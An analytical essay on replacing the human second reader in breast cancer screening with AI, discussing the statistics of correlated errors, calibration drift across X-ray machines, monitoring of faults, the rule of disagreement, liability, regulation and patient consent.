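Suppose that second readers miss 17 per cent of cancers on average, and that miss rates vary between readers with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. If 40 readers share the work equally and their miss rates are independent, the programme's overall miss rate has a standard deviation of only 5/√40, or about 0.8 points. If one AI system replaces them, and such systems have the same average and spread as human readers, the standard deviation is the full 5 points. If miss rates follow a normal distribution, about one programme in six would then miss more than 22 per cent of cancers, which would practically never happen with 40 independent readers.

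The expected number of missed cancers is the same whether a programme uses one AI system or forty readers, and so is the risk to any one woman before anybody knows which reader or system she will get. But the actual number is less predictable with one AI system, because a fault in it can affect every case rather than one reader's share.

The remaining human reader limits the harm from a faulty system. If the system's extra misses are spread evenly over all cancers, a system that misses 5 percentage points more than expected adds only 0.85 points to the joint miss rate, because the first reader finds 83 per cent of those cancers. Even a broken system that cleared every woman would leave the programme with single reading and a miss rate of 17 per cent, about twice the 8.65 per cent for two humans in the earlier example. Human reading is a weaker safeguard in AI triage, where a wrongly low score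 can remove the second human and also reassure the one who is left.

An obvious reply is that human readers are not independent either. They take the same courses, work with the same X-ray machines and get tired in the same long sessions. If ρ is the correlation between any two readers' deviations, the average of 40 readers deviates by

5 × √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/40)

This comes to 2.3 points when ρ is 0.2 and 3.6 points when ρ is 0.5. Hiring more readers would barely help, since the shared part does not average out. The reply is therefore sound in principle, but how much it matters depends on whether the things that disturb an AI system also disturb people.

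### When the images change

Kelly and colleagues followed their work on archived mammograms with a live test at 12 London screening sites, run by two services, between November 2023 and February 2024. The AI system read new mammograms as they arrived, but its output had no effect on anyone's care. The analysis covered 9,266 cases. The team had set the system's recall thresholds using older images, mostly from 2016, so that it would recall at most 2 percentage points more women than the first human reader. After about two weeks they found it was recalling far more than that and raised the thresholds.

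| | First reader, initial period | AI, initial threshold | First reader, later period | AI, adjusted threshold |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Service 1 | 3.8% | 11.3% | 4.7% | 6.7% |
| Service 2 | 5.3% | 12.3% | 4.7% | 10% |

The adjustment brought the first service just within the target and left the second more than 5 points above the first reader. The system still distinguished cancers from healthy tissue as well as it had on the archived images, scoring a breast with cancer higher than one without about 98 per cent of the time. But this check counted only the 73 cancers found at that screen, so it could not have shown whether the system had begun to miss a kind of cancer that the human readers also missed.

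Kelly and colleagues attribute the shift to several changes since 2016, including newer X-ray machines, higher specificity among human readers, and a different mix of cases. The newer machines alone could explain much of the shift, since in the archived images the system recalled 6.3 per cent of women imaged on an older Hologic model and 10.9 per cent of those imaged on its successor.

A change of software can have the same effect as a change of machine. In Aberdeen's records from 2016 to 2020, the share of women whom one AI system would have recalled roughly tripled after the X-ray machines' software was upgraded, while the share recalled by human first readers changed little. De Vries and colleagues therefore allowed no changes to the machines during GEMINI, their later study of a different AI system at the same service. Even so, the AI system recalled 14.6 per cent of women, compared with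 13.0 per cent in the earlier data used to set its thresholds. They suggest that natural variation or a software change shortly before the study may explain the difference. With more than 10,000 women, sampling chance alone is an unlikely explanation. The vendor had advised recalibrating the system before the study, but time and governance constraints prevented this.

All these faults produced too many flags, which creates extra work but is hard to overlook. A fault that produces too few is more dangerous. In *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices*, Blum, Morant and colleagues (2026) tested one commercial system on 22,673 mammograms from a Swiss programme that used three makes of machine. They first chose the single threshold that gave the best balance of sensitivity and specificity over all the images, then the best threshold for each make.

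| | Siemens | Philips | GE |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Mammograms flagged, shared threshold | 23.5% | 5.0% | 22.7% |
| Screen-detected cancers not flagged, shared threshold | 2 of 62 | 12 of 33 | 2 of 20 |
| Mammograms flagged, separate thresholds | 12.9% | 8.4% | 17.2% |
| Screen-detected cancers not flagged, separate thresholds | 4 of 62 | 8 of 33 | 2 of 20 |

With the shared threshold, the system failed to flag 14 per cent of the cancers found at screening overall, but 36 per cent of those found on Philips machines. With a separate threshold, it flagged only some of these missed cancers, so calibration was not the whole problem. Blum and colleagues suspect that the system had seen too few Philips images in training, since most of its training images came from Siemens, GE and Hologic machines. Its licence covered all three makes in the programme, and neither the programme nor its radiologists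 knew beforehand that the scores would differ so much between makes.

The radiologists show no sign of the same weakness. Their sensitivity was 94.3 per cent on Philips images, 95.2 per cent on GE and 83.8 per cent on Siemens, but the data include only 15 interval cancers, all from the first year, so these differences may be due to chance. AuntMinnieEurope's *Mammographic image quality impacts performance of AI more than radiologists* describes an experiment in which Verboom and colleagues added noise, blur and contrast faults to 80 mammograms and gave them to 13 radiologists and two commercial AI systems. The faults affected the AI systems' performance more than the radiologists'. So although people share their equipment, a fault in it seems to affect their reading less. The reply may still hold for shared training and fatigue, which these findings don't address.

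Scarce training data does not always have such a large effect. Warren and colleagues report that only 0.9 per cent of the images used to train the Google system came from Siemens machines, which make up 16 per cent of the machines in the NHS programme. In their study, the AI arm was 5.7 percentage points less sensitive than the human arm on Siemens images, but those images included only 35 cancers, so the difference amounts to two women. Kelly and colleagues tested the same system on data that included a service where all 23,400 women were imaged on Siemens machines, and described its performance as essentially consistent across makes.

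About 94 per cent of the women in the London analysis by Warren and colleagues had their mammograms on Hologic machines, which make up only 52 per cent of the national stock. GE machines make up another 31 per cent but hardly appear in the study. The finding that replacement did no harm therefore applies mainly to Hologic machines.

### Images the AI system never reads

Another, much simpler fault in GEMINI was an old coding error that ended the computer session whenever a mammographer had been inactive for 30 minutes. As a result, the images of 4,992 women, 29.1 per cent of those eligible, never went to the AI system. These women seem to have been a roughly random group, since their cancer and recall rates matched those of the others. The error did them no harm, because two humans read every mammogram regardless.

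About 36 per cent of the women had no AI reading, counting the 1,260 examinations that the system declined (the one in ten mentioned earlier). If the service had already replaced its second readers, it would have saved about 32 per cent of screening reads instead of the theoretical 50 per cent.

In London, Warren and colleagues excluded 4,354 women (8.7 per cent) because the system could not read their images. In the Swiss programme, the machine at one site was incompatible with the AI system until September 2023, so Blum and colleagues could not include 4,256 mammograms.

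A missing reading is manageable as long as the screening software records it as missing. If the software recorded it as "no suspicion", the woman would get only one reading without anyone knowing.

### Catching a fault, and what it costs

The simplest way to monitor the system is to track the share of women it flags. In a service that screens 1,000 women a week and expects the system to flag 6.5 per cent of them, chance typically moves the weekly figure by about 0.8 percentage points, so a jump to 11 per cent would stand out almost at once. In the London test, the system typically finished its reading 18 minutes after the screen, and the first human reading came two days later, so a service could check each day's flags before anyone acted on them.

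Flag rates are a poor guide to missed cancers, however. At 8 cancers per 1,000 women, a system that suddenly missed a quarter of the cancers it normally detects would flag at most 2 fewer women per 1,000 screened, a drop too small to distinguish from weekly variation. Detecting that fault requires data on outcomes, which accumulate slowly. Kelly and colleagues estimate that comparing the system with human readers to within 5 points in any one subgroup of women requires 150 to 200 screen-detected cancers. They estimate that this would take 10,000 to 15,000 examinations, though at the cancer rate in their own data it would take 20,000 or more. Their study covered two months at two services and included far too few examinations for this comparison.

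An AI system's faults do more damage than one human reader's, but they are much easier to measure and to correct for everyone at once. A reader who sees 5,000 cases a year, the English minimum, encounters about 40 cancers, so an estimate of that reader's miss rate from one year has a standard error of about 6 percentage points. A miss rate 5 points higher than colleagues' would be hard to distinguish from chance. An AI system that did the work of 40 such readers would encounter 1,600 cancers, which would reduce the standard error to about 1 point. However, interval cancers take a long time to appear, and the service may upgrade the AI system or the imaging machines before they do.

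Test images with known answers give a quicker check. British screen readers test themselves on such images in the PERFORMS quality-assurance scheme. In *The evaluation of artificial intelligence in mammography-based breast cancer screening*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2025) ran a commercial AI system on 1,200 mammograms that 1,258 human readers had assessed in the scheme. *Monitoring AI software updates in mammography* describes using quality-assurance images to compare two versions of one product. A service can also run an updated version on its archived examinations before accepting it. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* (Larsen, 2026) reports such a test of two versions of Transpara on 117,709 Norwegian examinations.

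Old images can be used to test a new version of the AI system, but not to show how it will respond to future X-ray software. De Vries and colleagues suggest using realistic breast phantoms, physical models that staff could X-ray on the machine after each change. Putting off machine upgrades, as they did, works for a seven-month study, but a screening service cannot do so for years. Most of this monitoring needs more data and expertise than one screening service has. The objectives of EDITH, the English trial, include a method of surveillance for national use and comparisons of accuracy by AI vendor and by X-ray system, according to its ISRCTN registration.

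When a human reads every mammogram alongside the system, each cancer that the human flags and the system clears goes to arbitration within days. This safeguards the patient, and a run of such cases gives early warning of a blind spot in the system. Neither benefit extends to cancers that the human also misses. Having one human reader requires about half as much human reading as double reading does.

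A fallback to two human readers covers outages and excluded women, and Kelly and colleagues regard it as necessary. During a short outage the service can wait, since a screening mammogram is rarely urgent. A long outage requires spare readers who have stayed in practice, and keeping them costs money. If 40 people each read the minimum of 5,000 cases and replacement cuts screening reads by 46 per cent, as in London, the remaining reads are enough to keep about 22 of them at the minimum. A service that lets the others go saves money but loses most of its fallback.

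Using different AI systems at different sites limits how many cases a fault in one system can affect. With four independent systems sharing the work equally, the deviation in the earlier example falls from 5 points to 2.5. But each system reads a quarter of the cases, so the service needs four times as long to measure any one of them equally well. It also has to manage four contracts and maintain four sets of thresholds. The systems may not be independent, because four products could fail together if their developers train on similar images or if AI systems in general perform poorly on noisy ones.

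Blum and colleagues raise standardising the X-ray machines as a way to keep scores comparable. A programme with one make of machine needs only one threshold, but a single software upgrade could then disturb every reading in the country in the same week.

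## What a human second reader provides besides a verdict

Error rates measure only a reader's verdicts. A clinician who reads second can also explain a verdict, relate it to the woman's history, answer for it, and teach or learn from the other reader. The human judgement explanation holds only if these contributions protect patients and a machine cannot supply them.

### Reasons that a colleague can question

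Kempt and Nagel (2021), in *Responsibility, second opinions and peer-disagreement*, treat a second opinion as the judgement of an equal. When two physicians differ, neither may simply ignore the other. Each can ask what the other saw and why it matters, and the exchange may change someone's mind or show that they need more evidence. On their account, a diagnostic AI system cannot take part in such an exchange. Transparency techniques help a physician interpret the system's output, but the physician supplies the interpretation, and the system will not revise its output in response to a good argument.

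In much of screening, readers don't exchange reasons. A blinded second reader enters a decision without talking to the first, and if both clear the woman, nobody asks why. Reasons matter once someone has flagged her. In Germany, the environment ministry's *Brustkrebs-Früherkennungs-Verordnung* (2018), the ordinance that governs breast screening, then requires both readers to assess the images together, normally with at least one other qualified person. If an AI system that only draws boxes replaced one of the readers, the others would have one fewer colleague to question.

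This may be a limit of image-reading software more than of machines in general. Current language models can defend a diagnosis and revise it when a user objects, though they may revise too readily, given the deference that Everett and colleagues observed. The standard that Kempt and Nagel set also seems within reach. They expect physicians to point to the evidence and medical knowledge that support the diagnosis, not to report what went on in their heads. Yielding to good arguments while resisting bad ones is harder, and people do not always manage it either. Radiologists in Norway sometimes talked each other out of recalling a woman who later turned out to have cancer.

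Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, doubt that reasons are necessary. They argue that patients and regulators can reasonably accept a human-AI team's output if the team has a record of reliability at the same task, together with other signs such as stability after updates. Kempt and Nagel had anticipated part of this argument. They say that a track record is a general argument that cannot settle a particular disagreement. The two positions seem to suit different decisions. A service needs a track record to choose a second reader, while an arbitrator needs information about the particular shadow in dispute.

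### History and earlier images

The German ordinance also requires a written medical history before the examination and requires readers to consider the previous screening images. The AI system in the London study did not use earlier images, but that was a limit of one product, since software can compare two images and process a written history.

Human second readers do not always have the patient's earlier images. In *Artificial intelligence-assisted double reading of chest radiographs*, neither the AI system nor the external radiologist who reviewed its findings had them. The system looked only for abnormalities that the first radiologist had failed to report, which is the most common kind of error in radiology. If that radiologist had reported a nodule but wrongly called it benign, the system would not have flagged the case, whereas a human second reader might have questioned the interpretation.

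Clinical history helped the radiologists in the experiment by Agarwal and colleagues. But arguments about context are often based on bedside care, where a physician can see how ill a patient looks and hear what worries them. A screening reader usually works from images and notes, which contain less that only a person could take in.

### The rule of disagreement

Kempt and Nagel would let hospitals use AI for second opinions under a "rule of disagreement". The physician diagnoses first and the AI system second. If the two diagnoses match, the physician's diagnosis stands. If they conflict, a second physician must give an opinion. Physicians then remain responsible for every diagnosis, and the hospital saves a human second opinion whenever the diagnoses match.

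One argument for the rule is an analogy. A physician asks a colleague for a second opinion, and the colleague disagrees but dies before they can discuss it. However good the colleague's record, the physician should not just adopt the dead colleague's diagnosis, because nobody can now explain it or answer for it. It would be more sensible to ask someone else.

The order of the opinions matters too. In a shorter piece, *Meeting the challenges of using automated second opinions*, Kempt and Nagel warn that physicians may be tempted to look at the machine's answer first and fit their own diagnosis to it. One remedy they suggest is a system that responds only after the physician has given a diagnosis.

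Reader replacement with human arbitration and the limited form of replacement simulated in Aberdeen both follow this rule almost exactly. The Aberdeen simulation missed none of the cancers that ordinary double reading had found.

Jongsma and Sand (2022), in *Agree to disagree*, object that agreement needs justifying as much as disagreement does. They argue that a physician who requests a second opinion must already explain why they were unsure and why they chose that colleague. This argument is weak for screening, where every woman gets a second reading automatically. Their stronger argument is that two readers can reach the same conclusion for different reasons, or by coincidence, so it is unclear whether one opinion confirms the other until someone knows the reasons.

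In screening, a radiologist and an AI system may both recommend recalling a woman because of different spots on the image. The system in the London study sometimes marked the wrong place even in women who had cancer. At a service that arbitrates only disagreements, two such recommendations would count as agreement, and the woman would go straight to the clinic. Software could detect the mismatch by comparing the marked positions, but this wouldn't work for two decisions to clear a woman, because neither reader marks anything.

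Jongsma and Sand conclude that a consistent version of the rule would also require a second physician when the first agrees with the AI system. The system would then save no work and would slow diagnosis, which they consider a considerable reason to reject the rule. They suggest making AI systems more interpretable and training physicians to oversee them instead.

Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma (2026), in *The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine*, add that the rule reduces AI to a "confirmation machine", whose output needs explaining only when it differs from the physician's. This is partly right, because under the rule a cancer that only the machine detects leads to treatment only if a human accepts the finding, and the London arbitrators dismissed most of the early cancers along with most of the false alarms. But the term understates the role of a system that can bring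 a case to another physician.

Pozzi and colleagues also reject the assumption that one side of a disagreement must win. In their invented case, a 75-year-old with a small blood clot in the lung has a history of bleeding. An AI system recommends a full dose of blood thinners, while the physician prefers to monitor the patient without treatment. The disagreement might lead the physician to a short course of the drug, which neither had proposed. Consulting a second physician could waste time in an emergency and might only add a third recommendation.

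Those two objections matter less in screening, which is seldom urgent and offers fewer choices. The idea of a middle course is more useful. German lung cancer screening already has a middle category for findings that do not amount to a concrete suspicion but justify another scan in less than a year. Breast screening programmes could treat dismissed AI flags similarly. In London, women whose flags were dismissed were still at higher risk, so inviting such women back early might be worth testing. Pozzi and colleagues advise against any standard protocol for all disagreements, but a service that reads thousands of mammograms a week needs one.

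### When both readers wrongly clear a woman

Suppose a woman has a small cancer, but the first reader clears her and the AI system scores her below the threshold. Under the rule of disagreement, no second physician looks at her images, and she gets a letter saying all is well. Pozzi and colleagues call agreement on a wrong answer "false confirmation", and it may also make the clinician more confident in that answer.

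A woman gets the same letter whether two humans clear her or a human and the AI system do, but the two kinds of agreement may not be wrong equally often. The London figures allow a rough comparison. Among women whom two humans had cleared, about 1 in 130 had a cancer within 39 months, compared with about 1 in 160 among those whom a human and the AI system had cleared. Agreement with the AI system was therefore slightly better evidence that a woman was healthy, at least partly because the system flagged more women. Both figures include cancers that nobody could have seen at the time.

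The remedy Jongsma and Sand imply would require many readings for each extra cancer found. In ScreenTrustCAD, the first radiologist and the AI system both cleared about 50,600 women, and the second radiologist's flags led to the detection of 8 more cancers among them. That is one cancer for every 6,300 readings, more than the 5,000 cases an English reader must read in a year. In the southern Netherlands, an ordinary second reading found an extra cancer about every 1,250 readings. The programmes differ, but the gap is large enough to suggest that a second human finds far fewer extra cancers after an AI system has agreed with the first reader. All three readers could also still miss the same cancer.

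A cheaper option is to be stricter about what counts as agreement. Kempt and Nagel describe a concurring opinion as one given with a "sufficiently high confidence level". By that standard, a score just below the recall threshold would not count as a concurring opinion, and a second human would read the case. This might catch some of the cancers that van Winkel and colleagues describe, which the AI system had scored only slightly too low. It would not help with a cancer that the system scored as plainly normal.

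### Responsibility and blame

Of the things a human second reader provides besides a verdict, responsibility is the one a machine is least able to provide. A system cannot apologise, lose its licence or explain itself to a court in its own right. But a programme needs somebody to answer for each decision, and that does not require two human readers. The *Richtlinie des Gemeinsamen Bundesausschusses über die Früherkennung von Krebserkrankungen* (2026), the German directive on cancer screening, puts every breast screening unit under one or more named physicians who take charge of the women's care. Those physicians would still be in place if an AI system read second.

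It is less clear who would be liable for a mistake. According to *Governing Artificial Intelligence in Radiology*, the law has traditionally held clinicians liable, but it is unsettled when an algorithm shares in the decision. *Radiologist burnout* cites a European Society of Radiology survey in which 41 per cent of respondents expected the radiologist to be legally responsible for harm involving AI, and another 41 per cent favoured sharing responsibility with the manufacturer.

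Experiments with mock jurors suggest how a court might apportion blame. Garris (2025), in *Fault Lines*, describes one by Michael Bernstein and colleagues at Brown University. More than 1,300 members of the public read about radiologists whom patients were suing over missed findings. In one case the radiologist had overlooked bleeding in the brain, and the share who sided with the patient depended on what the AI system had done:

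| What participants read about the AI system | Sided with the patient |
|---|---:|
| Nothing | just over 56% |
| It also missed the bleeding | 50% |
| It also missed the bleeding, and a stated share of its all-clears are wrong | about a third |
| It found the bleeding | nearly 75% |

No version of the experiment included a human colleague who had found the bleeding, so it cannot show that jurors punish radiologists more for overriding a machine than for overriding a person. An earlier correct opinion from either may make a miss look worse. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* quotes the radiologist Leonard Berlin's observation that jurors find it hard to excuse a missed abnormality once someone has pointed it out to them.

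A follow-up, *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice claims*, varied whether the radiologist read the scan before seeing the AI system's flag. The flag was correct, and the radiologist had wrongly found no bleeding. When the radiologist had read the scan only once, after seeing the flag, 106 of 142 participants (75 per cent) sided with the patient, compared with 74 of 140 (53 per cent) when the radiologist had read it both before and after. A first reader in blinded double reading automatically has a record of an independent opinion, but an arbitrator who overrules an AI flag usually does not, because the flag is the reason for the review.

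Co-author Grayson Baird says in Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* that such penalties discourage radiologists from disagreeing with AI, and that patients then undergo unnecessary tests. This reluctance could undermine reader replacement, which relies on arbitrators to reject false alarms.

The jurors seem to have reasoned much as Kempt and Nagel do, treating agreement with the AI system as at least a partial excuse. For the patient, agreement on a wrong answer is the worst outcome, because nothing prompts anyone to look again. But these were hypothetical American cases about emergency scans, and a court may take a different view of a screening reader who never saw the AI system's output.

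### What laws and guidance require

Germany's breast screening ordinance requires two qualified people to read each mammogram independently. Each must read images from at least 5,000 women a year, or 3,000 in the first year of screening work. The ordinance does not mention AI, but software can hardly count as a qualified person, so replacing a reader with AI would presumably require changing the law. The 2026 directive still names the ordinance as part of the programme's legal basis.

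NHS guidance in England requires a second reading, and the EDITH trial's registration specifies two human experts for final decisions. Sweden is evidently more flexible, since Capio Sankt Göran has used one radiologist and an AI system in routine screening since 2023.

Under Germany's 2024 regulation on lung cancer screening for smokers (*Lungenkrebs-Früherkennungs-Verordnung*), a radiologist reads each scan first without detection software and then with it. A second radiologist, from a centre that specialises in lung cancer, reads the scan only if the first finds something that needs follow-up. The two then decide together.

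This gives less protection against misses than the rule of disagreement. If the software marks a nodule and the first radiologist dismisses it, the ordinance does not require anyone else to look. The second human can correct a false alarm but never sees a cancer the first reader has dismissed. German law thus has no general rule that two humans must read every screening image.

German opinion on breast screening may also be shifting. The impartial members of the Federal Joint Committee, which issues the screening directive, commented on a proposed amendment to the breast ordinance. They cited the addition of AI to double reading as an example of technology that is becoming more important for maintaining the service (G-BA, 2025). A German clinical guideline quoted by DocCheck goes further, saying that AI used as a substitute could reduce specialists' workload with results at least as good.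 It calls for the German programme to try this soon.

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, as Pozzi and colleagues quote it, requires that the people overseeing any high-risk AI system be able to "disregard, override or reverse the output" where appropriate and proportionate. An arbitrator who can dismiss AI flags would seem to satisfy this requirement, which does not call for two readers. But the requirement offers little protection when the first reader and the system both wrongly clear a woman, because there is nothing to override. If the reading is blinded, perhaps no human has seen the system's answer.

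Pozzi and colleagues complain that provisions of this kind leave open when a human should overrule the machine. Overruling it can be dangerous. In their example, staff overruled a computerised safety system on the Smiler rollercoaster at the British theme park Alton Towers, and the crash that followed seriously injured five people.

### What patients know and accept

A German screening leaflet on the website of the town of Bargteheide promises women that at least two doctors assess each mammogram independently. If AI replaced one of the readers, this would be false for most women, so a service would have to tell them about the change even if the results were just as good. The AI Act will not necessarily ensure that it does. A policy brief by Global Health Hub (2026) on AI in German breast screening warns that complying with the law does not guarantee that patients get an understandable account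 of AI's part in their care.

There is little direct evidence on whether women would accept the change. Pozzi and colleagues suggest that patients may be more willing to accept AI if a human can overrule it, and cite a 2021 questionnaire by Lennartz and colleagues, which was conducted at a single medical centre and covered AI across medical care. Someone who wants a doctor to have the final say might be content with human arbitration, or might object if they learned that no second doctor sees most of the images. A useful survey would state both facts and give the detection and recall rates before asking women whether they would accept the change.

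### Practice, training and loss of skill

Kempt and Nagel worry more about over-reliance than about their rule eroding physicians' skills. They do not expect erosion, because physicians would still make the first diagnosis and resolve disagreements. That shows physicians would still need their skills, but people can lose skills they need if they practice too little.

In screening, how much practice readers get depends on how the service distributes the remaining work. A reader who still reads 5,000 cases a year will see about as many cancers as before. The loss is more likely to be to the profession, which would need fewer readers. If the service kept every reader and gave each one fewer cases, their skills would be at greater risk.

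When one of the two readers is in their first year, the German ordinance requires a third, experienced reader to assess the images. If a beginner were paired only with an AI system, no other person would check the images of women whom both cleared. A service could keep human double reading for beginners, though this would reduce the savings.

Two human readers also give each other feedback. A reader who discusses a disagreement may learn what a colleague noticed, and the colleague may learn why it was harmless. An AI system could provide some of this feedback by marking what the reader overlooked, especially if the service later reported how the case turned out. Mostly the reader would benefit, since the system would not improve until its developer changed it. Readers also learn outside second reading. In Germany, for example, regional reference centres train and advise them.

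It is still unclear whether readers become less accurate after losing a human partner. The screening studies described earlier compared detection, recalls and workload, but none reported how well readers performed without AI after working with it for a long time. A British service could find out by comparing its readers' scores on the PERFORMS test images before and after it replaced the second reader.
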